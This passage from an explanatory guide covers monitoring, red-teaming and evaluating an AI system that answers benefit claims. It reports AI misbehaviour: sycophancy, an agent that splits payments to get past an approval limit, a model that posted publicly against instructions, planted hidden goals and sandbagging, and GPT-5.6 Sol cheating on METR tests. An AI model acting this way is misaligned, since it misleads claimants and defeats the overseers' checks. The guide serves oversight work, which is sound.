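| 44th | 2.13 |
| 52nd | 2.68 |
| 60th | 3.23 (alarm) |

*Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that the floor at zero stops a good run from hiding a later deterioration. Without the floor, 300 correct answers in a row would take the total down to −6.2, and it would then take 14 consecutive errors to set off the alarm.

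How well the chart works depends on two averages: how many checks it takes to detect a real rise, and how many pass between false alarms. For a threshold h, the standard approximations are:

checks to detection ≈ (h + e^(−h) − 1) ÷ average gain per check at 4%

checks between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) ÷ average loss per check at 2%

The average gain per check at a 4% error rate is 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or about 0.0079. The average loss per check at a 2% error rate is 0.98 × 0.0206 − 0.02 × 0.693, or about 0.0063. With a threshold of 3 and 100 checks a week, staff would detect the rise after about 260 checks (2.6 weeks) and have a false alarm about every 2,500 checks (25 weeks).

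Both figures are somewhat low because the approximation ignores overshoot, which is how far the last error carries the total past the threshold. In the example, the total went from below 3 to 3.23. Because each error adds 0.693, the chart behaves as if its threshold were slightly above 3. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives formulas that include overshoot. A direct calculation for this chart gives averages of roughly 290 and 3,400 checks.

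The choice of threshold is a compromise between speed and false alarms. These figures use the simple approximation:

| Threshold | Checks to detect a rise to 4% | Checks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 (1.4 weeks) | 690 (7 weeks) |
| 3 | 260 (2.6 weeks) | 2,500 (25 weeks) |
| 4 | 380 (3.8 weeks) | 7,800 (78 weeks) |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 would reveal the rise 1.2 weeks sooner. The office sends about 2,800 answers in that time, so roughly 55 fewer claimants would get a wrong answer because of the rise. But staff would get about seven false alarms a year instead of two, and might start to ignore them.

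More checking makes detection faster and false alarms rarer. With 200 checks a week and a threshold of 4, staff would detect the rise in 1.9 weeks and have a false alarm every 39 weeks, both better than with 100 checks and a threshold of 3.

*Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that, for a given limit on false alarms, the cumulative-sum rule has the shortest possible worst-case delay in detecting a change. The proof assumes that the error rates before and after the change are known. If errors rise only to 3%, this chart will take about twice as long to detect the change, while a serious fault that raises them to 10% will set off the alarm after about 60 checks.

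### Why weekly significance tests mislead

An office without a chart might test each week's result at the usual 5% level. At an error rate of 2%, the chance of finding five or more errors in 100 answers is about 5%, so staff would investigate whenever they found five or more. This rule is sensible for a single week, but over 52 weeks the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%, and staff would have one every 20 weeks on average.

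The weekly rule would detect a rise to 4% after an average of 2.7 weeks, about as quickly as the chart with a threshold of 3. But the chart has fewer false alarms, about one every 34 weeks (by the direct calculation), because it also uses the evidence from earlier weeks.

Some people instead add each week's answers to all the previous ones and test the total again. Every new test is another chance to be misled by luck, so this also causes more false alarms. Months of good results can hide a recent rise in errors.

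Sequential tests avoid the problem by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole series of looks. Suppose the supplier announces a new model and staff want to know whether it is wrong 4% of the time instead of 2%. They add up the same scores as before, but without the floor at zero. If the total is S, the results so far are e^S times as likely at 4% as at 2%. When the true rate is 2%, this ratio averages 1 however long the test goes on, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A ratio of 20 corresponds to a total of about 3. Staff can therefore check the total after every answer and reject the new model if it reaches 3, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting it wrongly.

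The usual version, the sequential probability ratio test, also has a lower limit at which staff accept the model. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care units in England and Wales, used limits of 2.9 and −2.9 for a 5% chance each of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting, and 4.6 and −4.6 for a 1% chance of each. With the 5% limits, the office would need about 330 checks on average to reject a model with a 4% error rate and 420 to accept one with a 2% error rate. A test with a fixed number of checks and the same chances of a wrong decision would need about 800.

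The same guarantee isn't possible for the cumulative-sum chart, because the test restarts each time the sum returns to its floor of zero. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* points out that the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% as monitoring continues. It recommends choosing a number of checks, simulating many charts of that length for a process that hasn't changed, and setting the threshold so that only an acceptable share of them reach it. An office that makes 5,200 checks a year could, for example, accept a 20% chance of a false alarm each year.

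### Changes that developers have reported

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers.

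The automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. Two days of early usage data and user feedback made the problem clear, and the company began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The trial couldn't have been much of a safeguard, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem. A benefits office that monitored only thumbs-up ratings could miss a similar problem, because people would rather be told they will get £150 than £120.

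Later that year, Anthropic had three faults in its serving software at once. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives these dates and causes:

| Began | Cause | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Software sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | 4 September |
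| 25 August | A wrong setting gave unlikely pieces of text a high probability | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 2 September |
| 25–26 August | New code exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for the computer chips | The most probable next piece of text sometimes disappeared from consideration | 4 and 12 September |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. Its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* that it had identified the causes.

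The routing fault shows why a small nightly test can easily miss intermittent problems. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, then on average only one or two of 200 test questions will go there, and the answers may still be right. Anthropic has since committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use. The stray characters would have been easier to catch, because software can search every answer for Thai letters without knowing the right answer.

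Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the software around the model that caused problems in March and April 2026. They affected Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and two related products. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster, then reversed this on 7 April after users complained. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse, and removed it four days later.

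Customers who reached the same models directly, through their own software, were unaffected. A test of the model alone would have shown no change, so an office needs to run its fixed questions through its own instructions and search program. The instruction to be brief had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic saw its effect only with a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. In a set of 200 questions, a drop of three percentage points is six questions.

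Outsiders can sometimes see such a change in their own records. InfoQ (2026) describes how a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code towards editing first. The symptoms she reported closely match Anthropic's account, though it doesn't confirm everything in her report. The benefits office could similarly count how many handbook searches the system makes per answer.

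Slow drift is harder to notice than a fault. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI looked into complaints that the model was overfamiliar and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without that personality and grew over several versions. Staff and users noticed the increase, and word counts confirmed it.

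Errors can build up gradually over several updates. If an office's error rate starts at 2% and each of five updates adds 0.4 percentage points, the rate reaches 4% even though no single update looks alarming. Staff should therefore compare each version with the original trial as well as with the previous version.

In all these cases, users helped reveal the problem. That may be partly because nobody writes up a fault that goes unnoticed. A benefits office shouldn't rely on complaints, since claimants seldom notice a wrong earnings limit.

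### Monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions

An agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. Suppose the office's agent may make payments of up to £500 but needs a caseworker's approval for anything larger. The agent works out that a claimant is owed £1,200 and makes three payments of £400. A program that checks payments one at a time will allow all three. Someone who looks at the whole sequence will see that the agent has paid £1,200 without approval.

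Longer tasks also give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of being one the office would not want, a task of 10 actions has about a 1% chance of including such an action, and a task of 500 actions has a 39% chance.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model built to work on its own for very long periods took unwanted actions that the company's earlier tests had not caught. In one case, it published results on a public website although its user had told it to post them only to the messaging service Slack. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so a model that respects a limit early in a task may not respect it hours later.

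OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that reviews the sequence of actions so far for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

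This evidence is encouraging but fairly thin. OpenAI gives no figures for the share of unwanted actions caught or for false alarms, and it notes that a replayed model may not repeat what it did the first time. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and the company has been adjusting it to interrupt users less often.

The random checks need to change too, from single actions to whole tasks. If caseworkers review 300 single actions by the office's agent and find nothing wrong, they have learned almost nothing about sequences like the three payments. They should choose tasks at random, read each one from the claimant's request to the last action, and enter it on the chart as one result. Each check takes longer, so the office will collect results more slowly and take longer to notice a rise in failed tasks.

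## Searching for failures with red teams

The office's agent might exceed its £500 payment limit only when a claimant is owed a large sum, and a month of random checks could easily miss such a case. A red team would create one on purpose, because its job is to find out whether an assumption can fail. Random sampling is used to estimate how often it fails.

A red team's failure rate doesn't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. If a team asks 200 questions designed to confuse the system and gets 30 wrong answers, that doesn't mean claimants will get wrong answers 15% of the time, because claimants don't choose their questions that way. The team has learned that the system fails on those 30 questions and probably on others like them.

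### The steps of a search

The team starts by choosing an assumption narrow enough to attack, such as "The system applies the age exceptions in chapter 14." The team can list the situations in which that assumption might be false, but "The answers are accurate" is too broad for this.

Next, the team writes down what would count as a failure. Otherwise people will argue afterwards about whether an answer failed if it gives the wrong limit but links to the right paragraph. The definition can also change the result a lot, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failures under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest adds other answers that should have been refusals, as well as gibberish.

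The red team should follow up anything odd, such as an answer that mentions age and then ignores it. Its tests also have to reach the situation it wants to check. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports that in some test runs the agent never had an opportunity to misbehave. If no payment above £500 comes up, the team has learned nothing about whether the agent respects the payment limit.

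The team should record how hard it searched, including the hours spent, the tools used and the version of the system tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a template that also covers what counts as one trial, which is easy to get wrong. An expert who asks 100 questions, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial. For a second trial, someone else has to start again without knowing what the first person did.

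Someone has to confirm each finding. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes red-teaming software that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that repeated the harmful phrase. Simple scoring programs of this kind flag roughly 90% of real failures and 30% of harmless replies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeed. The program will flag 45 of them along with 285 harmless replies, so only 14% of the flagged replies will be real failures. If a person then reads every flagged reply and accepts 95% of the real failures and 2% of the others, 88% of the accepted replies will be real failures.

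A caseworker at the office can confirm that a limit is wrong by checking the handbook. She should also repeat the question several times, since an answer that is wrong once in 20 tries needs a different response from one that is always wrong. Staff should record a confirmed failure as a defeater for the assumption.

### What an empty search shows

When a red team finds no flaws, the system may be sound or the team may have searched badly. To tell which, the office needs to know how often the team finds flaws when they exist.

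Suppose a colleague plants ten flaws in a copy of the system and the team finds eight. The team then searches the real system, which staff think has a 30% chance of containing a flaw of this kind, and finds nothing. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 would have a flaw and the team would miss it in 60 of them. The other 700 would have no flaw. So 60 of the 760 empty searches would be wrong, and the chance of a flaw falls from 30% to about 8%:

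chance of a flaw after an empty search = (prior × miss rate) ÷ (prior × miss rate + 1 − prior)

| Share of flaws the team finds | Chance of a flaw after an empty search, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

Ten planted flaws give only a rough estimate of the team's ability. If the team finds eight of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the chance that a flaw remains could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

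The formula also assumes that the team never reports a flaw in a sound system. Kaur gives a more general version:

odds of a flaw after an empty search = odds before × (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

q₁ is the chance that the search reports a failure if the system is unsafe, and q₀ is the chance that it does so if the system is acceptable. In one of Kaur's invented examples, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, so a search that reports no failure would lower a 30% chance of a flaw to about 5%. In another, q₁ is still 90% but q₀ is 85%. The same result then lowers the chance only to 22%, because the team reports failures in most acceptable systems too. A team's high rate of successful attacks is therefore poor evidence that its failure to find a flaw is informative.

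A search designed to avoid false alarms can also miss real failures. *CleanScore* (2026) simulated audits of whether a model has an unfair advantage on the public form of a test. Its strict rule for declaring an advantage raised a false alarm in at most 0.4% of audits. But on one set of questions, the rule detected a planted advantage of ten percentage points in only 5% of 200-item audits. If the probability of such an advantage was 30% before the audit, a clean result would lower it to about 29%.

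If a second team with the same success rate also found nothing, and its misses were independent of the first team's, the 8% would fall to under 2%. Misses often aren't independent, though. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra search each of 24 flawed medical models three times. It found the flaw in all three runs for 23 models and in no run for the other. Repeating the same search would have added nothing, so a second search should use different people or methods.

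### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers measure this ability with auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw and another looks for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the goal. That is encouraging, but with four teams the underlying success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

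AI agents can play the same game repeatedly, whereas people can't replay it once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings with tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. A different agent, which held hundreds of conversations at once, found seven of ten other planted behaviours, but a person then had to read many suspicious transcripts.

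A red team's task is harder when some of the systems it examines are sound. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which concealed their abilities in tests. The other three were sound but had odd habits, such as switching languages. In 160 person-hours, with access to the models' internals but no permission to train them, the team judged only one model correctly. It missed one of the two that concealed their abilities and flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it caught the one it had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues rightly say that five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but that team's failure to find a problem in a model would not have been a good reason to trust it.

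*AuditBench* is much larger, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to admit to it. An AI investigator (Claude Haiku 4.5) questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool, which had another model write a varied set of prompts. Tools for examining a model's internals did worse than this, even though they require much more access. Some of them lowered the success rate because the investigator spent its time on false leads. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models, averaging 51.3% across the tools for the easiest group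 of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

Some of the misses may be the fault of the people who planted the flaws. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 *AuditBench* models against an unmodified Qwen model. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in over half of their responses to relevant prompts and clearly more often than the unmodified model. An office that plants flaws should make the same check, so that it doesn't unfairly mark a team down for missing a flaw that hardly ever appears.

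Liu and Yang's experiment had the highest success rate. They trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then planted errors such as reversing the effect of a risk factor. GPT-6 Astra could only send in patient details and see the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%) and missed only the smallest of the reversals. It also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed, mostly because they described real but small effects. The program couldn't find what was described in 15% of the reports it checked.

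The searchers in these experiments succeeded between 13% and 96% of the time. An office therefore can't assume that a published success rate applies to its own searchers, and has to plant flaws and measure how often they find them.

### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

People plant flaws they can think of, and searchers often think of the same ones. Searchers also know there is probably something to find. In their prompt, Liu and Yang even named the three kinds of problem the auditor should report, the same three kinds they had planted. A program written to look for those kinds found all 24.

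Software testing offers some direct evidence. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) compared artificial and naturally occurring bugs, using eight tools that try to crash programs by feeding them huge numbers of inputs. The typical artificial bug took less time to find.

Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a behaviour into their language models may have left traces that a naturally acquired behaviour would not. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that tools for examining a model's internals performed very differently depending on how researchers had trained the behaviour in, even when the behaviour was equally strong. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model should also remain as capable as the original model, which earlier studies seldom measured.

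Planted flaws can also be harder to find than real ones. The people who made the underperforming models for Taylor and colleagues were trying to defeat the searchers, whereas nobody designs an ordinary handbook error to escape notice. For accidental errors, though, it seems safer to assume that the measured rate is too high. If the office's team would find only 40% of real flaws instead of 80%, a search that found nothing would leave a 20% chance of a flaw, compared with the 8% calculated earlier. The office can bring the measured rate closer to the real one by planting copies of errors that really happened.

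### Projecting rare failures to a year of use

Some failures are rare enough for a test to miss but common enough to matter over a year. The office sends 120,000 answers a year, so a failure that affects one answer in 10,000 should happen about 12 times. A test of 1,000 answers would miss it 90% of the time. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about commercial models, which answer so many questions that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent.

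Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a small test. The same question can get a good answer on one try and a bad one on the thousandth, so they estimate each test question's chance of a bad answer instead of recording a single pass or fail. They then use the highest of these estimates to project the highest chance in a much larger set of questions.

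The projection converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. The line relates a score to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least that high. Extending the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 gives a forecast for the worst of 100,000 questions.

Here is a simplified example with two measured points in place of ten:

| Number of questions | Chance of failure for the worst one | −ln p | |
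|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 6.9 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.6 | measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 3.1 | projected |
| 100,000 | 13% | 2.0 | projected |

When the number of questions grows from 100 to 1,000, −ln p falls by a third. The method assumes that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase.

Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models from 2024, mostly with questions about how to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a system look safer than it is.

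If the projection for 10,000 questions is 4.6% but could be off by a factor of ten, the true figure could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 46%. That may be precise enough to decide which failure to work on first, but not to promise claimants anything.

The forecasts also assume that later questions resemble those in the test. If none of the office's 1,000 test questions involves a claimant under 25, extrapolating from the results won't reveal a failure that affects only that age group. The method also doesn't account for attackers who adapt to what they see.

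Later methods try to measure rare failures more directly by breaking them into stages. Suppose one answer in 100 starts down a wrong path, and one in 1,000 of those ends in a serious failure. The overall rate is one in 100,000, but researchers can measure each stage with a few thousand samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the chances of successive stages in this way to estimate events as rare as one in a billion. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift their effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling, but it requires reading the model's internal state, which an office that rents a commercial model usually can't do. All these methods also need someone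 to specify in advance which failure to measure, and a red team can help with that.

### Objections and replies

A common criticism of red-teaming is that its results depend as much on the team as on the system. Anthropic concedes that auditors vary in skill and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. More time and access also changed the outcome for Taylor and colleagues. The criticism is fair, and planting flaws is the best response because it shows what a particular team can find with the time and access it has. This won't improve a weak team, but the office will know not to treat that team's failure to find flaws as evidence that there are none.

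*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports concerns that, without agreed standards for scope and assessment, red teaming can be done merely for show. An organisation could hold a two-hour session, find nothing, and announce that its system has been red-teamed. Publishing the effort spent and the success rate on planted flaws would make it harder to present such a session as adequate testing. Kaur says that laboratories often build models known to have a dangerous capability, which could be used to measure this rate, but almost never report how often their searches find it.

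Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, which would make a search of the real system less effective than the planted flaws suggest. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real instructions and code, which raised their measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8%.

Red-team results go out of date. A search that finds no failures applies only to the version the team examined, and attackers learn new methods even if the system stays the same. Confirmed failures stay useful for longer, because staff can add them to a fixed set of questions that the system answers every night. These nightly tests show whether an old failure has returned, but finding new ones takes another search. If the budget is limited, a small search after every major change is probably better than one large search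 before launch.

### Where the benefits office should start

Suppose a red team of two caseworkers and a software developer has a week. Several of the six assumptions behind the £150 answer are better tested by other methods. Random checks can measure the overall error rate, and repeating a fixed set of questions can reveal that the model has changed. The team should start with assumptions that could fail badly without those methods detecting it.

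The caseworkers should first test the assumption that an answer fits the claimant's circumstances. If 50 claimants a month fall under one exception and all get a wrong answer, a random sample of 300 answers will contain only one or two of them, and reviewers may miss even those. Searching for these failures takes less work because the handbook lists the exceptions. The caseworkers can write a question for each one, then try two exceptions at once, or mention the claimant's age several messages before asking about earnings. They would count an answer as a failure if it stated an entitlement that the handbook denies to that person, or if the system didn't ask for a fact that the answer depends on.

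The red team should also attack the other assumption, that nobody has tampered with the inputs, because random checks of ordinary questions can't test it. Someone who finds a way to steer the system can reuse it and tell others, and the office's agent can pay out £500 at a time without approval. The team should work on a copy of the system that can't make real payments, and count it as a failure if an uploaded document changes a limit in an answer or causes a payment the rules don't allow.

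Before the team starts, a colleague outside it should plant both kinds of flaw, missing exceptions and weaknesses to tampering. The caseworkers know the rules and might find eight of ten planted exceptions, but only one of five planted weaknesses. If the team then found nothing in the real system, a 30% suspicion of each kind of flaw would fall to 8% for missing exceptions but only to 26% for weaknesses to tampering. The office would have good reason to pay a security specialist to repeat the search for those weaknesses.

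## When the evaluation itself deserves doubt

A test score is also an output that people take on trust. The office relies on its trial when it says that 2% of answers are wrong, and it may have chosen its supplier because of published scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. Anyone who relies on such a score assumes that the answer key is right, that the model earned its points through the skill the test was meant to measure, and that the software around the model didn't determine the result. They also assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, that it couldn't reach anything outside the test, and that the marking was accurate. Each of these assumptions has failed at organisations with far more money and expertise than a benefits office.

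### Wrong answer keys

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each problem. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures came from the models' limits or from flaws in the test.

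OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

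Those problems were in the audit because a model had trouble with them, so the share of flawed problems in the whole set is probably lower. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems. If nobody could solve those 82 without guessing, a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best models were already close to that score, and a lead of a point or two meant very little.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and human engineers put the number at 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Nobody gave the unflagged tasks the same review.

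Broken tasks can raise a benchmark score as well as lower it. If only 70% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are sound, the model with the best score, 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. In others, the model may have guessed a missing detail or seen the solution before.

Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, contains hundreds of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that the review had found errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 of these and removed 12. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of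 problems*, scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

That suggests errors in the answer key matter less for choosing between two models than for measuring a model's error rate, which is what the office needs to do. If 1% of the expected answers in its trial are wrong, a system with a true error rate of 2% will appear to have an error rate of almost 3%.

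Staff can catch many of these mistakes before the trial by having a second caseworker answer a sample of the questions without seeing the key. After the trial, they should first check questions where several good models give the same answer and it differs from the key. The models may share an error, but the key may also be wrong.

### Questions the model has already seen

Benchmarks made from public material can also be contaminated, meaning that the test's questions or answers were in the text a model learned from. OpenAI began to suspect contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem's description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

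To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. All three could reproduce part of the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a prompt containing only a problem's identification number.

This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained from it. A model may have memorized the fix for one problem and solve the next without having seen the answer. The best way to find out is to write new problems of the same difficulty, keep them private, and compare scores on the old and new sets. The office can use questions that claimants sent last month. If it takes its test questions from the public help pages instead, the model may have memorized those answers in training and still do badly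 on questions the pages don't cover.

### Cheating, and three answers to one question

A model can also cheat during a test, even if it has not seen the answers before. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

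METR's estimate depended heavily on what it did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows why the gap is so wide. Suppose a model completes 90% of tasks that take a person one hour. Of ten tasks that take a person 16 hours, it solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. METR's method fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

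| Treatment of the four cheating attempts | Success at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 4 of 10 | 10 hours |
| Left out | 4 of 6 | 57 hours |
| Successes | 8 of 10 | about 1,800 hours |

In the middle row, the odds of success are 9 to 1 at one hour and 2 to 1 at 16 hours. Task length doubles four times over that range, so the odds fall by a factor of about 1.46 per doubling. They reach 1 to 1 after another 1.84 doublings, at 57 hours. In the bottom row, the odds fall so slowly that the curve doesn't reach 50% until 1,800 hours. Four attempts have therefore moved the estimate from 10 hours to about a year of full-time work, although no task in the example takes longer than two days.

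METR's real task set has the same weakness. The Decoder reports that only five of the set's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a time horizon estimate far above 16 hours comes mostly from extending the curve.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success makes the estimate too high if it couldn't. Leaving the attempts out looks neutral, but a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't do, and then the remaining tasks flatter it. It also left METR with no data at all for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR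 says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

A better remedy, where time allows, is to block the shortcut and run the task again. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In one set-up, Anthropic identified 11 answers that the model had reached by an unintended route. When Anthropic blocked the leaks, the model still got eight of the 11 right, so marking all of them wrong or all of them right would have misrepresented its ability.

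Cheating is easier to spot in a record of the model's actions than in its final answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' history. A simple program can search the logs for any attempt to open the history, the hidden tests or the answer key. Keeping those files out of the model's reach is better still.

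### One model, two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. The games are the same for every model, but someone has to write the harness, the software that shows the model each position and passes on its moves.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

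| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores in ARC Prize's summary, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that differed in both reasoning effort and harness. The gap between harnesses is 36 points when both runs use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference between the summary scores. Astra did better with no reasoning under the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning under the Standard harness.

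OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, since the same model had beaten commercial video games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), staff read through some of the model's attempts and noticed that it kept working out the game from scratch. The harness was deleting the model's private reasoning after each move, and its oldest moves once the record grew too long. After OpenAI changed the two settings responsible, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

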